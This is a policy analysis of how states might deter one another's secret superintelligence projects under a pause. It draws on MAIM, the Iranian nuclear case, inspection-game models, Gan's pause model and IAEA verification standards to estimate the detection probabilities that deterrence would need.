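MAIM therefore works only if rivals can detect a bid for dominance, can disable it, and would accept the risk of escalation. Hendrycks and his co-authors think detection is fairly easy, because satellites can photograph large data centres and AI companies are poorly protected against spies. They think disabling a bid is also fairly easy, since a state could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres or threaten other assets only if those failed. They expect bombing to be unnecessary in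 most cases.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments would run these risks because doing nothing looks worse. A rival with a vastly more powerful AI threatens everyone else's survival, whether it controls the AI or loses control of it. To stop sabotage from growing into a war, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate. They also want large data centres to be put far from cities, and states to agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

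Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in a voluntary pause, and expect states to break any treaty that isn't backed by a threat of force. But the same threat could enforce a restraint agreement. An agreement would also make the threat easier to use, because once the parties have declared their data centres, any undeclared one is a violation, and nobody has to work out how close it is to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, which would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer services.

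### What rivals could see

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers that is otherwise sympathetic to MAIM, disputes the claim about visibility. It argues that chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress because a better algorithm can matter as much as a bigger cluster. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations when it released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent much less than American companies spent on leading models. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence services to follow, and the work may be spread over many laboratories. Watching all of them takes a great deal of espionage, which can provoke a crisis because spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its secrets.

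Under a restraint agreement such as a pause, inspectors would look for forbidden work rather than try to rank dozens of busy laboratories. That would solve part of the problem, but a fast project could still finish while governments were arguing about the evidence. A new algorithm might, for example, let a small hidden cluster do in two months what everyone expected to take eighteen.

The commentary treats false alarms as an equally serious risk. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistakenly conclude that it was racing ahead, and trigger a sabotage plan, after which China retaliated. If each side knows that the other might attack on evidence like this, each has a reason to attack first.

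MAIM makes this danger worse by leaving the decision to whichever government is most alarmed. Hendrycks and colleagues say a state should expect to lose its project if any one rival finds the risk unacceptable. If three rivals each had an independent 5% chance of attacking by mistake during the life of an agreement, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 14%. Governments can't undo a mistaken bombing the way they can lift mistaken sanctions. Quick follow-up inspections make false alarms much less harmful when the response is a penalty, but they can prevent a mistaken attack only if the attacker is willing to wait for them.

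### Whether an attack would end the project

A state that expects an attack can put its data centre underground. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The site would be hard to cool and harder to enlarge, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. This argument is convincing for the world's largest data centres, but less so for a secret project under a pause, which only has to beat rivals who have stopped and might manage with a cluster small enough to fit in existing tunnels. A state could also dig the tunnels before signing any agreement.

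Dividing the work among several sites would also protect the project, because attackers would have to find and destroy most of them. But moving data between distant sites tends to slow training, and each extra site gives inspectors another chance of finding one. Dispersal therefore lowers r and probably raises p.

The state's ability to rebuild may be the more serious problem. An attack can destroy chips, which a state without its own chip industry would struggle to replace. But it does not erase what the researchers have learned, and a trained model fits on storage that one person can carry. An attack is therefore most useful before training is finished, when the evidence of a violation is weakest. By the time the evidence is conclusive, the state may already have moved a copy of the trained model elsewhere.

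Attacks on nuclear reactors have had mixed results. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq's secret weapons programme grew much larger afterwards. In 2007 Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor, which Syria never rebuilt.

### Iran

Iran's nuclear programme has led to inspections, sanctions, sabotage, a negotiated agreement and two wars. Iran secretly restarted the programme in the mid-1980s and got designs for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. An exile group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and in 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed a second, built into a mountain at Fordow. Neither plant had begun enriching uranium when outsiders found it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, believes Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran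 says its work has always been peaceful.

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran from 2006. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet wrecked many centrifuges at Natanz, but Iran replaced them and kept expanding. Much harsher restrictions on its oil sales and banks followed in 2012, and in 2015 Iran accepted a deal with six major powers and the European Union. Iran cut its centrifuges by about two thirds and sent nearly all its enriched uranium to Russia. It also accepted inspections that went far beyond the IAEA's usual ones (Bunn, 2026, *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*). The deal lengthened the time Iran would need to make material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

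President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to it. Iran began breaking the limits a year later. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. With a little more enrichment, to the 90% used in weapons, that was enough for as many as ten bombs. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran told the agency about a third enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that morning. On 22 June the US Air Force and Navy attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

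Iran had probably not decided to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* notes that neither the attackers nor the IAEA had produced evidence of such a decision, and that American intelligence agencies still reported in March 2025 that Iran was not building one.

Trump said the attacks had obliterated the programme. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reports that early intelligence assessments put the delay at only a few months. US defence officials later said about two years. The best case for the attacks is in *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress* by FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. The attacks left Iran without a working enrichment plant for the first time since 2006, which FDD considers more than diplomacy ever achieved. Even FDD claims only that they removed the near-term threat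 "at least temporarily".

A good deal of Iran's nuclear program survived the strikes. Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) explains that one storage area at Isfahan lies too deep for the largest American conventional bomb, so the United States hit the tunnel entrances instead. The uranium was in canisters about the size of a scuba tank, which Iran could have moved. The IAEA had lost track of Iran's centrifuge production in 2021, so nobody knew how many centrifuges there were to destroy. Iran was also building at another site that may be deeper than Fordow.

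The UN sanctions returned in autumn 2025. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, killing the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum in June. US officials said Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under the memorandum (CNA, *Iran agrees to dilute uranium under peace deal, says US*, 2026), and a few days later Vice President JD Vance said Iran had agreed to let inspectors return (The Straits Times, *Vance hails ‘good foundation’ for Iran deal after direct talks*, 2026). The ceasefire broke down in July. At about that time, James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, thought Iran could still produce a bomb in less than a year, though the head of the IAEA said the attacks had rolled the programme back significantly (Ynetnews, *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*).

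By mid-November inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites. The only place they had visited since June 2025 was the power station at Bushehr, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). Iran said it would not discuss monitoring while the US president was threatening to attack again. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the IAEA did not know exactly where the third enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material. On 4 December, Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Vance had met Qatari and Emirati officials to coordinate an approach to Iran, but that no direct talks were planned.

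### What the Iranian case says about denial

Iran still had no known nuclear weapon in December 2026, twenty-four years after the exposure of Natanz. Repeated force, sanctions and a deal that worked for three years have so far kept Iran from getting one. This is some evidence for a high r, but it is weaker than it looks because Iran may never have made a determined attempt to build a weapon.

The attacks caused delays, of between a few months and two years in 2025, and the attackers struck again within nine months. A delay could matter more for an AI project, because a bomb is still useful if it is finished two years late, while a lead in AI may have little value by then if rivals have used the time to catch up.

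Before the June 2025 attacks, the IAEA knew how much highly enriched uranium Iran had, but now it can verify neither the amount nor the location. The threshold formula treats the chance of detection (p) and the chance of denying the gain (r) as separate, but in Iran an attempt to deny the gain made the next violation harder to detect. Suppose an attack on a secret AI project has a 95% chance of stopping it, and the violator then has a 30% chance of rebuilding unseen and in time. The chance of denying the gain falls to about 67%.

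Despite years of threats, Iran came close to having a nuclear weapon, though the threats may have kept it from finishing one. Allison and Herzog describe states that want the bomb as choosing between hedging (building the capability and putting off the decision), hiding and sprinting. A state that is hiding may start to sprint if it fears exposure. Similarly, a threat to bomb secret AI projects could lead a government that expects discovery to put all its resources into finishing before it is bombed.

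The case also gives other states a reason to doubt that restraint would benefit them. Iran lost most of the benefits of the 2015 deal while it was complying, and both rounds of attacks came during a period of negotiations with the United States. Like the sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s, attacks on states that have not clearly broken the rules make L smaller. An Arms Control Association article concludes that the attacks may have ruined the chances of an effective nuclear deal for years.

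### Attacking a nuclear-armed state

Iran could not come close to destroying its attackers. It fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and later attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz, but the harm was survivable. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons that could survive an attack on a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never attacked, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. If Washington was unwilling to attack China before it had nuclear weapons, Beijing might reasonably expect the same restraint now.

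Whether an attack makes sense depends on how likely the project is to succeed. Suppose a government thinks a rival's project has a 5% chance of producing a decisive advantage, and that being dominated would be as bad as a nuclear war. An attack that was certain to work would then be worthwhile only if it added less than 5 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. If the government is only 50% sure that the project is real, the limit falls to 2.5 points. Many governments would guess that bombing a nuclear power's military site carries a larger risk.

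MAIM's supporters can fairly reply that the limit rises with the danger, so a government that gave the project a 50% chance of success would accept far more risk to stop it. Threats of force are therefore most believable against the most promising projects, which also offer the largest gain. But the attacker has to judge the project from outside, so a leader whose project is going well but looks unimpressive would have a large G and little reason to expect an attack.

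MAIM relies heavily on covert sabotage because it carries less risk of war than an open attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if sabotage fails, deterrence has to rest on missile threats and becomes unstable. They also list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI, especially where a country cannot convince others that it would not use AGI to dominate them. Even when covert sabotage works, it has a weakness as a deterrent, because a government that reveals what it could do to a rival's data centre helps the rival fix the vulnerability, and one that keeps quiet does not change the rival's estimate of r.

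The leader of a great power might guess that there is a 50% chance that rivals would dare to act and an 80% chance that they would succeed if they did. That makes r 40%, so even with certain detection, deterrence would work only for gains up to about 1.7 times the loss. An r of 90% is more plausible against a small state without nuclear weapons, including one that hosts a larger country's secret project, and the limit would then be ten times the loss.

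## How a rival's resumed development deters, and how soon detection must come

A government that would never risk bombing a nuclear power's data centre can still restart its own AI development. Doing so requires no attack and no coalition, and the government has little reason to keep a promise that the other side has broken. This kind of deterrence dates from the start of nuclear arms control. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, the first serious American plan for controlling atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would run atomic plants but could not defend them. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, explains that the plan would have spread the plants among the major powers, so a country that seized those on its own soil would gain little because the others could seize theirs. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn later argued that if countries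 could rearm quickly, none would gain by breaking a treaty. In 1984 the writer Jonathan Schell proposed abolishing nuclear weapons and relying on the ability to rebuild them, so that "factory would deter factory".

A rival's resumed development can deter a secret AI project only if the rival finds the project early enough to catch up and the race that follows leaves the violator worse off than complying would have. Iklé was complaining that the second condition usually fails when he wrote "heads you lose, tails we're even." That condition may hold for AI, because a race could end in a catastrophe that also destroys the violator.

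### The response window

Early inspection games modeled only whether the inspector finds a violation. Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus added a deadline in *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001). In their model, the inspector makes an agreed number of visits over a fixed period, the state violates at most once, and a discovery counts only if it comes within a "critical time" of the violation. Visits can miss a violation or raise a false alarm, and false alarms harm both sides. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), the three solved the game for a state that fixes its plan in advance, but found only some special solutions for a state that can watch the visits and adapt.

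Other models have no deadline for detection. In *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005), the violator tries to delay detection as long as possible, and in *Imperfect inspection games over time*, the inspector's loss is proportional to the delay. A deadline suits AI better if AI's military value grows in jumps, since late detection still does some good if that value grows steadily.

If an inspector visits monthly and each visit has a 60% chance of exposing the project, a critical time of three months allows three visits. The probability of finding the project in time is then 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. If the critical time is one month, there is only one visit and the probability falls to 60%.

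A rival has to discover a secret AI project early enough to respond before it finishes. If the project needs eighteen months and the rival needs six to get its own programme back to the same level, this response window is the first twelve months.

Many discoveries would come from a defector or a satellite photograph rather than a scheduled visit, and these could turn up on any day. The simplest way to model them is to assume a constant rate of m findings a month. The chance that nothing turns up for w months is then e^(−mw), so the probability of timely detection is

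p = 1 − e^(−mw).

At a rate of 0.1 a month, monitoring takes ten months on average to find a project. It finds 70% of projects within a twelve-month window, 45% within six months and 26% within three. To reach a given detection threshold, the rate has to be at least

m = −ln(1 − p*)/w.

A 90% threshold and a twelve-month window require a rate of 0.19. Either raising the threshold to 99% or cutting the window to six months doubles the required rate to 0.38.

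A constant detection rate is probably too optimistic over long windows. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) simulated a meter that measures the electricity use of a data centre supposedly serving only customers and looks for the regular rhythm of training. Against the best disguise found in the study, the meter flagged 44% of training runs within an hour. At a constant rate it would have flagged 97% within six hours and practically all within a day, but it actually flagged 75% and 87%. The meter caught the easy runs early, but for 25 of the 200 runs the evidence did not build up at all, however long the monitoring lasted. A violator would choose a project that is hard to find if it had the resources, and the disguise here required 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

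### What a caught state loses when the race resumes

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Texas A&M University economist Gan, combines the threat to restart, the response window and the cost of monitoring in one model. A leader and a follower have both paused. Each decides whether to keep to the pause or advance in secret, and each receives one of four payoffs.

| Outcome for one country | Symbol | Payoff |
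|---|---|---|
| It advances and the rival never responds | T | 3.2 |
| Both pause | C | 2.5 |
| Both race | R | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | S | 0.6 |

The payoffs are based on each country valuing survival at 1 and control of the world that advanced AI brings about at another 4, which the two countries split equally if both pause or both race. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all this value is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan chose all these numbers for illustration and says there is no evidence on which to base the values of survival and control.

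A country that discovers a violation in time gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts development and 0.6 if it keeps waiting. It therefore restarts, which makes its threat to do so credible. More generally, restarting has to recover enough control to justify the extra development cost and the extra risk to survival. Here, recovering half of the control, with a 60% chance of surviving the race, is worth 1.2, while the extra cost and risk total 0.8.

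In the terms used so far, the gain G is T − C, or 0.7, and the loss L is C − R, or 1.5. A timely discovery always leads to a restart that cancels the lead, so the denial chance is 100%. The detection threshold is

p* = 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5) = 32%.

This threshold is low, and it assumes no sanctions or sabotage. The loss comes entirely from the resumed race, with 0.9 from the higher risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the cost of development. If the window is twelve months, the required rate is 0.032 detections a month, so monitoring can deter a project even if it would take about 31 months on average to find it.

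The complying side would find this much less reassuring, because at the threshold a state that tried to break out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Holding its chance of success to 10% would take a detection rate of 0.19, six times the threshold rate.

In Gan's example neither country would pay for that. Monitoring costs each country 27 times the monthly detection rate, so the rate needed for deterrence costs 0.86. Cooperating is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so a country would rather race than spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. This limits the rate to 0.056, which gives a 49% chance of detection over twelve months. The two governments would therefore pay for enough monitoring for deterrence, but not enough for much assurance. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that these two aims of verification can conflict.

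Affordable monitoring doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Even after both governments accept monitoring, each still does best by advancing if it expects the other to advance, so a race remains an equilibrium. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed to reason this way in September 2026. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

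### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Gan's follower starts six months behind but would need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped. About four fifths of its initial progress comes from picking up what the leader already knows, and this help dwindles as the gap closes. In a simplified version with steady research, the catch-up time is

(1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

times the original lag, where u is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own progress when the leader stops. Without any borrowing the two times are equal. If borrowed progress is about four times the follower's own, catching up takes twice as long as the lag.

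Gan uses this catch-up time as the window for responding to a secret advance by the follower. In his main example, he assumes the leader can restart at once. For a secret advance by the leader, he assumes a window of twelve months.

The follower's catch-up time falls during the pause even if both countries comply, because they keep adding chips while their AI capability stays the same. Computing doubles every six months, so a secret project launched in month 24 starts with the same capability as one launched on the first day but sixteen times the computing. In the model, quadrupling computing doubles the pace of research, so the later project's own research starts four times as fast.

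| Month of the pause | Window (months) | Monthly rate needed to deter | Cost of that rate | Highest detection probability both would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 49% |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 43% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 38% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 33% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 27% |

The last column is calculated from Gan's other figures. The threshold stays at 32%, but reaching it in a shorter window requires a higher monthly rate of findings, which is a greater burden. The limit of 0.056 findings a month is enough only if the window is at least 6.9 months. The window falls below that at month 18.9, and from then on at least one country would rather race than bear the burden of reaching the threshold. This happens even though the leader's lead is the same as when the pause began and neither country has changed its aims.

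A treaty that fixed a detection standard at the start would have the same problem. Detecting a secret project within ten months is soon enough if the project launches on the first day, but one launched in month 12 would overtake the leader after 8.6 months.

This is awkward because the benefits of a pause grow with its length. In Gan's simulations, a race at full speed has an 80% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month mutual pause with continued safety research lowers this to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish developing advanced AI can stop the other country's AI from causing a catastrophe. If it can't, the 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79%.

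Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a similar worry about the "Plan A" proposal, which would hold back software while computing keeps growing. If computing grew a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, a breakdown in 2033 would lead to progress about 25 times faster than without the pause. A breakdown in 2040 would make progress about 600 times faster, so a takeoff that would have lasted a year might take a day.

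An agreement could make the window shrink more slowly by also limiting computing. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests a version that mainly restricts computing, which would also be easier to enforce. Gan finds that if computing doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If computing did not grow, the window would not shrink.

The secret project may also progress more slowly than Gan's figures imply if inspectors are good at counting chips. Gan assumes that the follower's secret project speeds up as the country's computing grows. But a project confined to hidden chips speeds up only if the state can hide more of them. New chips in declared data centres would help mainly if the state seized those centres, which inspectors on site would notice almost immediately.

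Overtaking a paused rival also might not be decisive. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to borrow from, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability. Even if the leader noticed nothing and waited out a 36-month pause, the leader would still be first to reach the final milestone, AI that beats top experts in every field, in month 39.6. So the example only fits a state that could do something valuable with a temporary lead, perhaps by using it before the leader restarts.

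### Closer rivals, cheaper monitoring and shared safety work

Gan also varies the example to see how long cooperation would last between other countries or on other terms. The agreement can begin only if the window at the start exceeds the window needed.

| Change to the example | Window at the start (months) | Window needed (months) | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 6.9 | 18.9 |
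| Follower's own research 42% as fast as the leader's | 7.6 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much computing as the leader, six months behind | 4.4 | 6.9 | never begins |
| Equal countries, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 6.9 | 12.4 |
| Equal countries, a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | 6.9 | never begins |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.0 | 6.9 | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 | 3.4 | 31.8 |
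| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 | 13.8 | never begins |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 12.0 | 5.4 | 25.5 |

A follower with more computing power relies more on its own research and less on borrowed progress, and only the borrowed progress fades as it catches up. Between countries with equal AI, the catch-up time is zero, because any secret progress puts the violator ahead. An agreement can then survive only if a small lead isn't decisive, so Gan measures the detection window by how large a lead must become to be decisive.

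The follower in the main example is weaker than China is likely to be. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, reports that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, which is close to Gan's six. But it also cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI computing and China 14%, about a fifth as much. Gan's follower does research as if it had less than 2% of the leader's computing. Under his assumption that quadrupling computing doubles the pace of research, China would work at 43% of the American pace, very close to the second row of the table, where cooperation ends after two and a half months. But a secret project could use only part of the country's chips, so the main example may be a better guide to a small hidden project than to a whole country.

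Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement more than any other change in the table. It would even let an agreement begin when the follower has as much computing power as the leader, since the 4.4-month window would then exceed the 3.4 months needed. Fast restarts also help a lot. If the leader needs two months to prepare, cooperation ends eight months sooner than if it could restart at once.

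Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In the simulations, a follower that did as much safety research as the leader would cut the remaining risk of a 36-month pause by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, and the detection threshold falls from 32% to 27%. Verifying the safety work would add to monitoring costs, but there would still be extra time as long as the total rose by less than 27%.

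Unequal prospects make an agreement harder to sustain. If the leader expected to win 55% of control in a race rather than 50%, and to keep that share during a pause, the follower would gain less from cooperating. Its threshold would rise to 38%, and cooperation would end at month 10.8.

### If the prize is much larger

Gan values control at four times survival. A government that expected a decisive advantage to settle the future of the world might value control far more. The table below applies Gan's formulas to larger prizes and different catastrophe risks. Only the 32% threshold is Gan's result, and the others are new calculations. Each column heading gives the risks when neither country advances, when one does and when both do.

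| Value of control (survival = 1) | Risks of 10%, 20% and 40% | Risks of 10%, 12% and 15% | Risk of 10% in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | 59% | 67% |
| 10 | 54% | 80% | 87% |
| 40 | 66% | 91% | 97% |
| Limit as the value grows | 70% | 95% | 100% |

With Gan's risks, the threshold never exceeds 70%, however large the prize. A country that cooperates or races still expects half of the control, which a catastrophe would destroy. A more valuable prize therefore increases both the gain from a breakout and the loss from returning to a dangerous race. For very large prizes, the gain stays at about 2.3 times the loss.

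If racing adds no risk of catastrophe, the loss from being caught no longer grows with the prize. A caught state still expects half the control, with the same chance of surviving to enjoy it, and loses only the 0.6 it would have saved on development. The gain from escaping detection still grows with the prize, so the detection probability needed to deter the state approaches 100%. This is Iklé's problem again, except that a caught state also bears a small research cost.

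Resumed development deters a leader mainly through fear of a two-sided race. A leader who trusts the country's own engineers might think a solo project no riskier than a pause, and still put the risk of a race at 40%. If control is worth 40, that confidence raises the detection probability needed to deter only from 66% to 72%. If the leader thinks a race is safe too, it rises to 97%. Resumed development is therefore a strong deterrent against governments that accepted a pause because they feared losing control of AI, but a much weaker one against a government that signed mainly to hold its rival back.

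The fear also raises each country's gain from cooperating, from 1.5 to 6.9 with Gan's risks and control worth 40. If monitoring costs no more than before, both can then afford a much higher rate of findings, and cooperation lasts until about month 32 even though the threshold has doubled. If the risk is 10% in every case, each country gains only 0.6 from cooperating and would pay for at most 0.022 findings a month. Deterrence would take 0.28, or 0.09 even with control worth only 4, so the agreement could not begin.

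*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) similarly argues that the more an agreement reduces the chance of catastrophe, the more security a state gives up by abandoning it, and the more stable the agreement becomes.

### When the threat to restart is hard to believe

Deterrence can also fail if a race is so dangerous that a government that discovers a violation may prefer to let its rival win. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, restarting development is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe in a race is below 53%. If control is worth 40, the limit rises to 93%, because the government has more to recover.

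The simulated race in Gan's scenario has a risk of 80%, twice the 40% he uses in the game. When he puts the simulated risks into the game, the leader would not restart development at the beginning of the pause, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the leader's threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race has a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the first day, but cooperating is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. This kind of deterrence seems to work well only within a fairly narrow range of race risk.

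A government might also hesitate for reasons outside the model, such as an election or a reluctance to admit that the agreement has failed. If the rival restarted after only half of timely discoveries, the chance of detection needed to deter a violator would double to 64%. If the rival restarted after less than 32% of them, even certain detection would not deter. A paper from Deep Cuts, a commission of American, Russian and German arms control experts, describes effective response as probably the weakest part of verification regimes.

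Countries can make a restart more believable by keeping chips, staff and plans ready, but this is hard to do for years. Ford lists the loss of expertise and the slow decay of programmes among the practical obstacles to relying on rebuilt nuclear weapons. Engineers who have spent three years on other work will need more than a week to resume frontier training. An AI programme would probably decay less than a bomb programme, since permitted AI work uses many of the same people and machines.

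Being ready to resume development quickly also creates danger. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, imagined a dozen countries with hair-trigger plans to rebuild their arsenals and targets already picked out for pre-emptive attack. In this "nervous world", as he called it, whoever got the first few weapons could coerce or disarm the others, so every crisis would become a nuclear crisis. Two countries prepared to restart AI development at a moment's notice would have some of the same worries, especially late in a pause, when the first to move could pull ahead in weeks. Each would watch the other for signs of a breakout, but some preparations for restarting would be indistinguishable from one.

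This makes false alarms more serious. Gan's model has none because it assumes every finding is true and public. If a complying country faced a 1% chance each month of a false finding that restarted the race, the chance over twelve months would be about 11%, and the threshold would rise from 32% to about 40%. Neither side could easily reverse a restart once its researchers had made progress.

The governments in Gan's model also decide only once. A country that advances is committed until the end, and its rival cannot punish it later or negotiate a new pause. Gan thinks repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, because a state that cheats today would lose the benefits of future agreements. That argument is weaker if a successful breakout is decisive, since the winner would no longer need its rival's cooperation.

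Gan's monitoring costs count only resources, such as inspectors and equipment. He notes Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because letting a rival see enough to check compliance can also expose military secrets. Inspectors who can tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model may also learn much about the country's permitted models and its defences. If that exposure cost each country 0.5 in Gan's units, only 1.0 would be left to spend on monitoring. The window needed would rise from 6.9 months to 10.3, and cooperation would end just before month 6 instead of at month 18.9.

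## What detection probability verification could reach

The probability of timely detection that verification could achieve is harder to estimate than the probability needed for deterrence, because nobody has ever carried out an inspection under an AI restraint agreement. The closest thing to an official standard comes from the IAEA, whose inspectors choose a detection probability before deciding how many containers of nuclear material to measure.

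The IAEA's detection goals are based on a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Baker notes that some critics think an eighth of that could be enough. The deadline for detecting a diversion depends on how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. In its 2001 glossary, the goal is to detect a diversion within one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months if they are still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

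The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives two levels of detection probability, 90% and 20%, and its 2022 glossary adds a middle level of 50%. If the response to detection is certain to deny the state its gain, a 90% chance of detection deters a state whose gain would be up to nine times what it would lose if caught. A 50% chance deters it only if the gain is no larger than the loss, and a 20% chance only if the gain is no more than a quarter of the loss.

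Inspectors reach the chosen level by sampling. If a store has N containers and a violator would have to empty D of them to get a significant quantity, they measure

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

containers, where β is the chance of missing the diversion. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers with a kilogram of plutonium in each, so that a violator has to empty eight. Inspectors need to measure 28 containers for a 20% chance of picking at least one empty one, 83 for a 50% chance and 251 for a 90% chance.

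The chance of detection is lower if the instruments can miss an emptied container. If they detect one only 80% of the time, measuring 251 containers gives about an 83% chance of detection, which deters a gain of five times the loss rather than nine times. A short deadline can lower the chance much further. If inspectors visit once a month and a state could use stolen metal after ten days, only a third of thefts begun on random days would meet a visit in time. The 90% standard would then give a detection probability of about 30%, though cameras and seals would raise it.

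The IAEA's 2022 glossary calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". The sampling percentages apply only to material that a state has declared. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* (Arno, 2022) describes how the agency searches for secret facilities by assessing what each state is technically able to do and then looking for signs that the state is doing it. A secret AI project would be much more like a secret facility than like a missing container of declared material.

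### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

Baker found no known attempt to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's standard inspections, which began in the early 1970s. The record can't show whether the inspections deterred every attempt or no state wanted to try. States that wanted a bomb mostly worked at undeclared sites.

Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Standard inspections caught only North Korea, in the episode described earlier. That is a detection rate of 14%, which would deter a state only if its gain were less than a sixth of its loss. The figure is crude because the sample leaves out states that inspections deterred and programmes that nobody ever discovered.

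The overall result was much better than 14%, because no state has acquired a nuclear weapon while a party to the treaty (North Korea left first). The programmes that inspectors missed all ended or came to light through intelligence work, war or a change of policy before they produced a bomb.

The negotiators of the standard agreements limited inspectors' power to search for secret sites because they expected intelligence agencies to find such sites, thought most countries could not build everything a weapons programme needs, and considered far-reaching searches politically unacceptable. After Iraq proved them wrong, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors take samples at suspect places almost anywhere in a country. Baker knows of no major failure under the Additional Protocol, but he also knows of only one state that pursued weapons while applying it: Iran, where inspectors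 found unexplained uranium particles at three sites. One success in one attempt is weak evidence of a high detection probability, since a system that catches half of all violations would have the same record half the time.

Inspectors still depend on national intelligence agencies to tell them where to look, and their inspections can be slow. In 2021 the IAEA had not finished checking for undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states with the protocol in force. The sensors used to detect nuclear tests have a better record. They picked up all six of North Korea's known tests, but a nuclear explosion shakes the ground for thousands of miles. Training an AI model is much harder to detect from a distance, though it needs a lot of equipment.

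### What each method could see of an AI project

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into watching declared data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden chips. They think the first two are technically manageable but expect the third to fail first as developers learn to do more with less computing.

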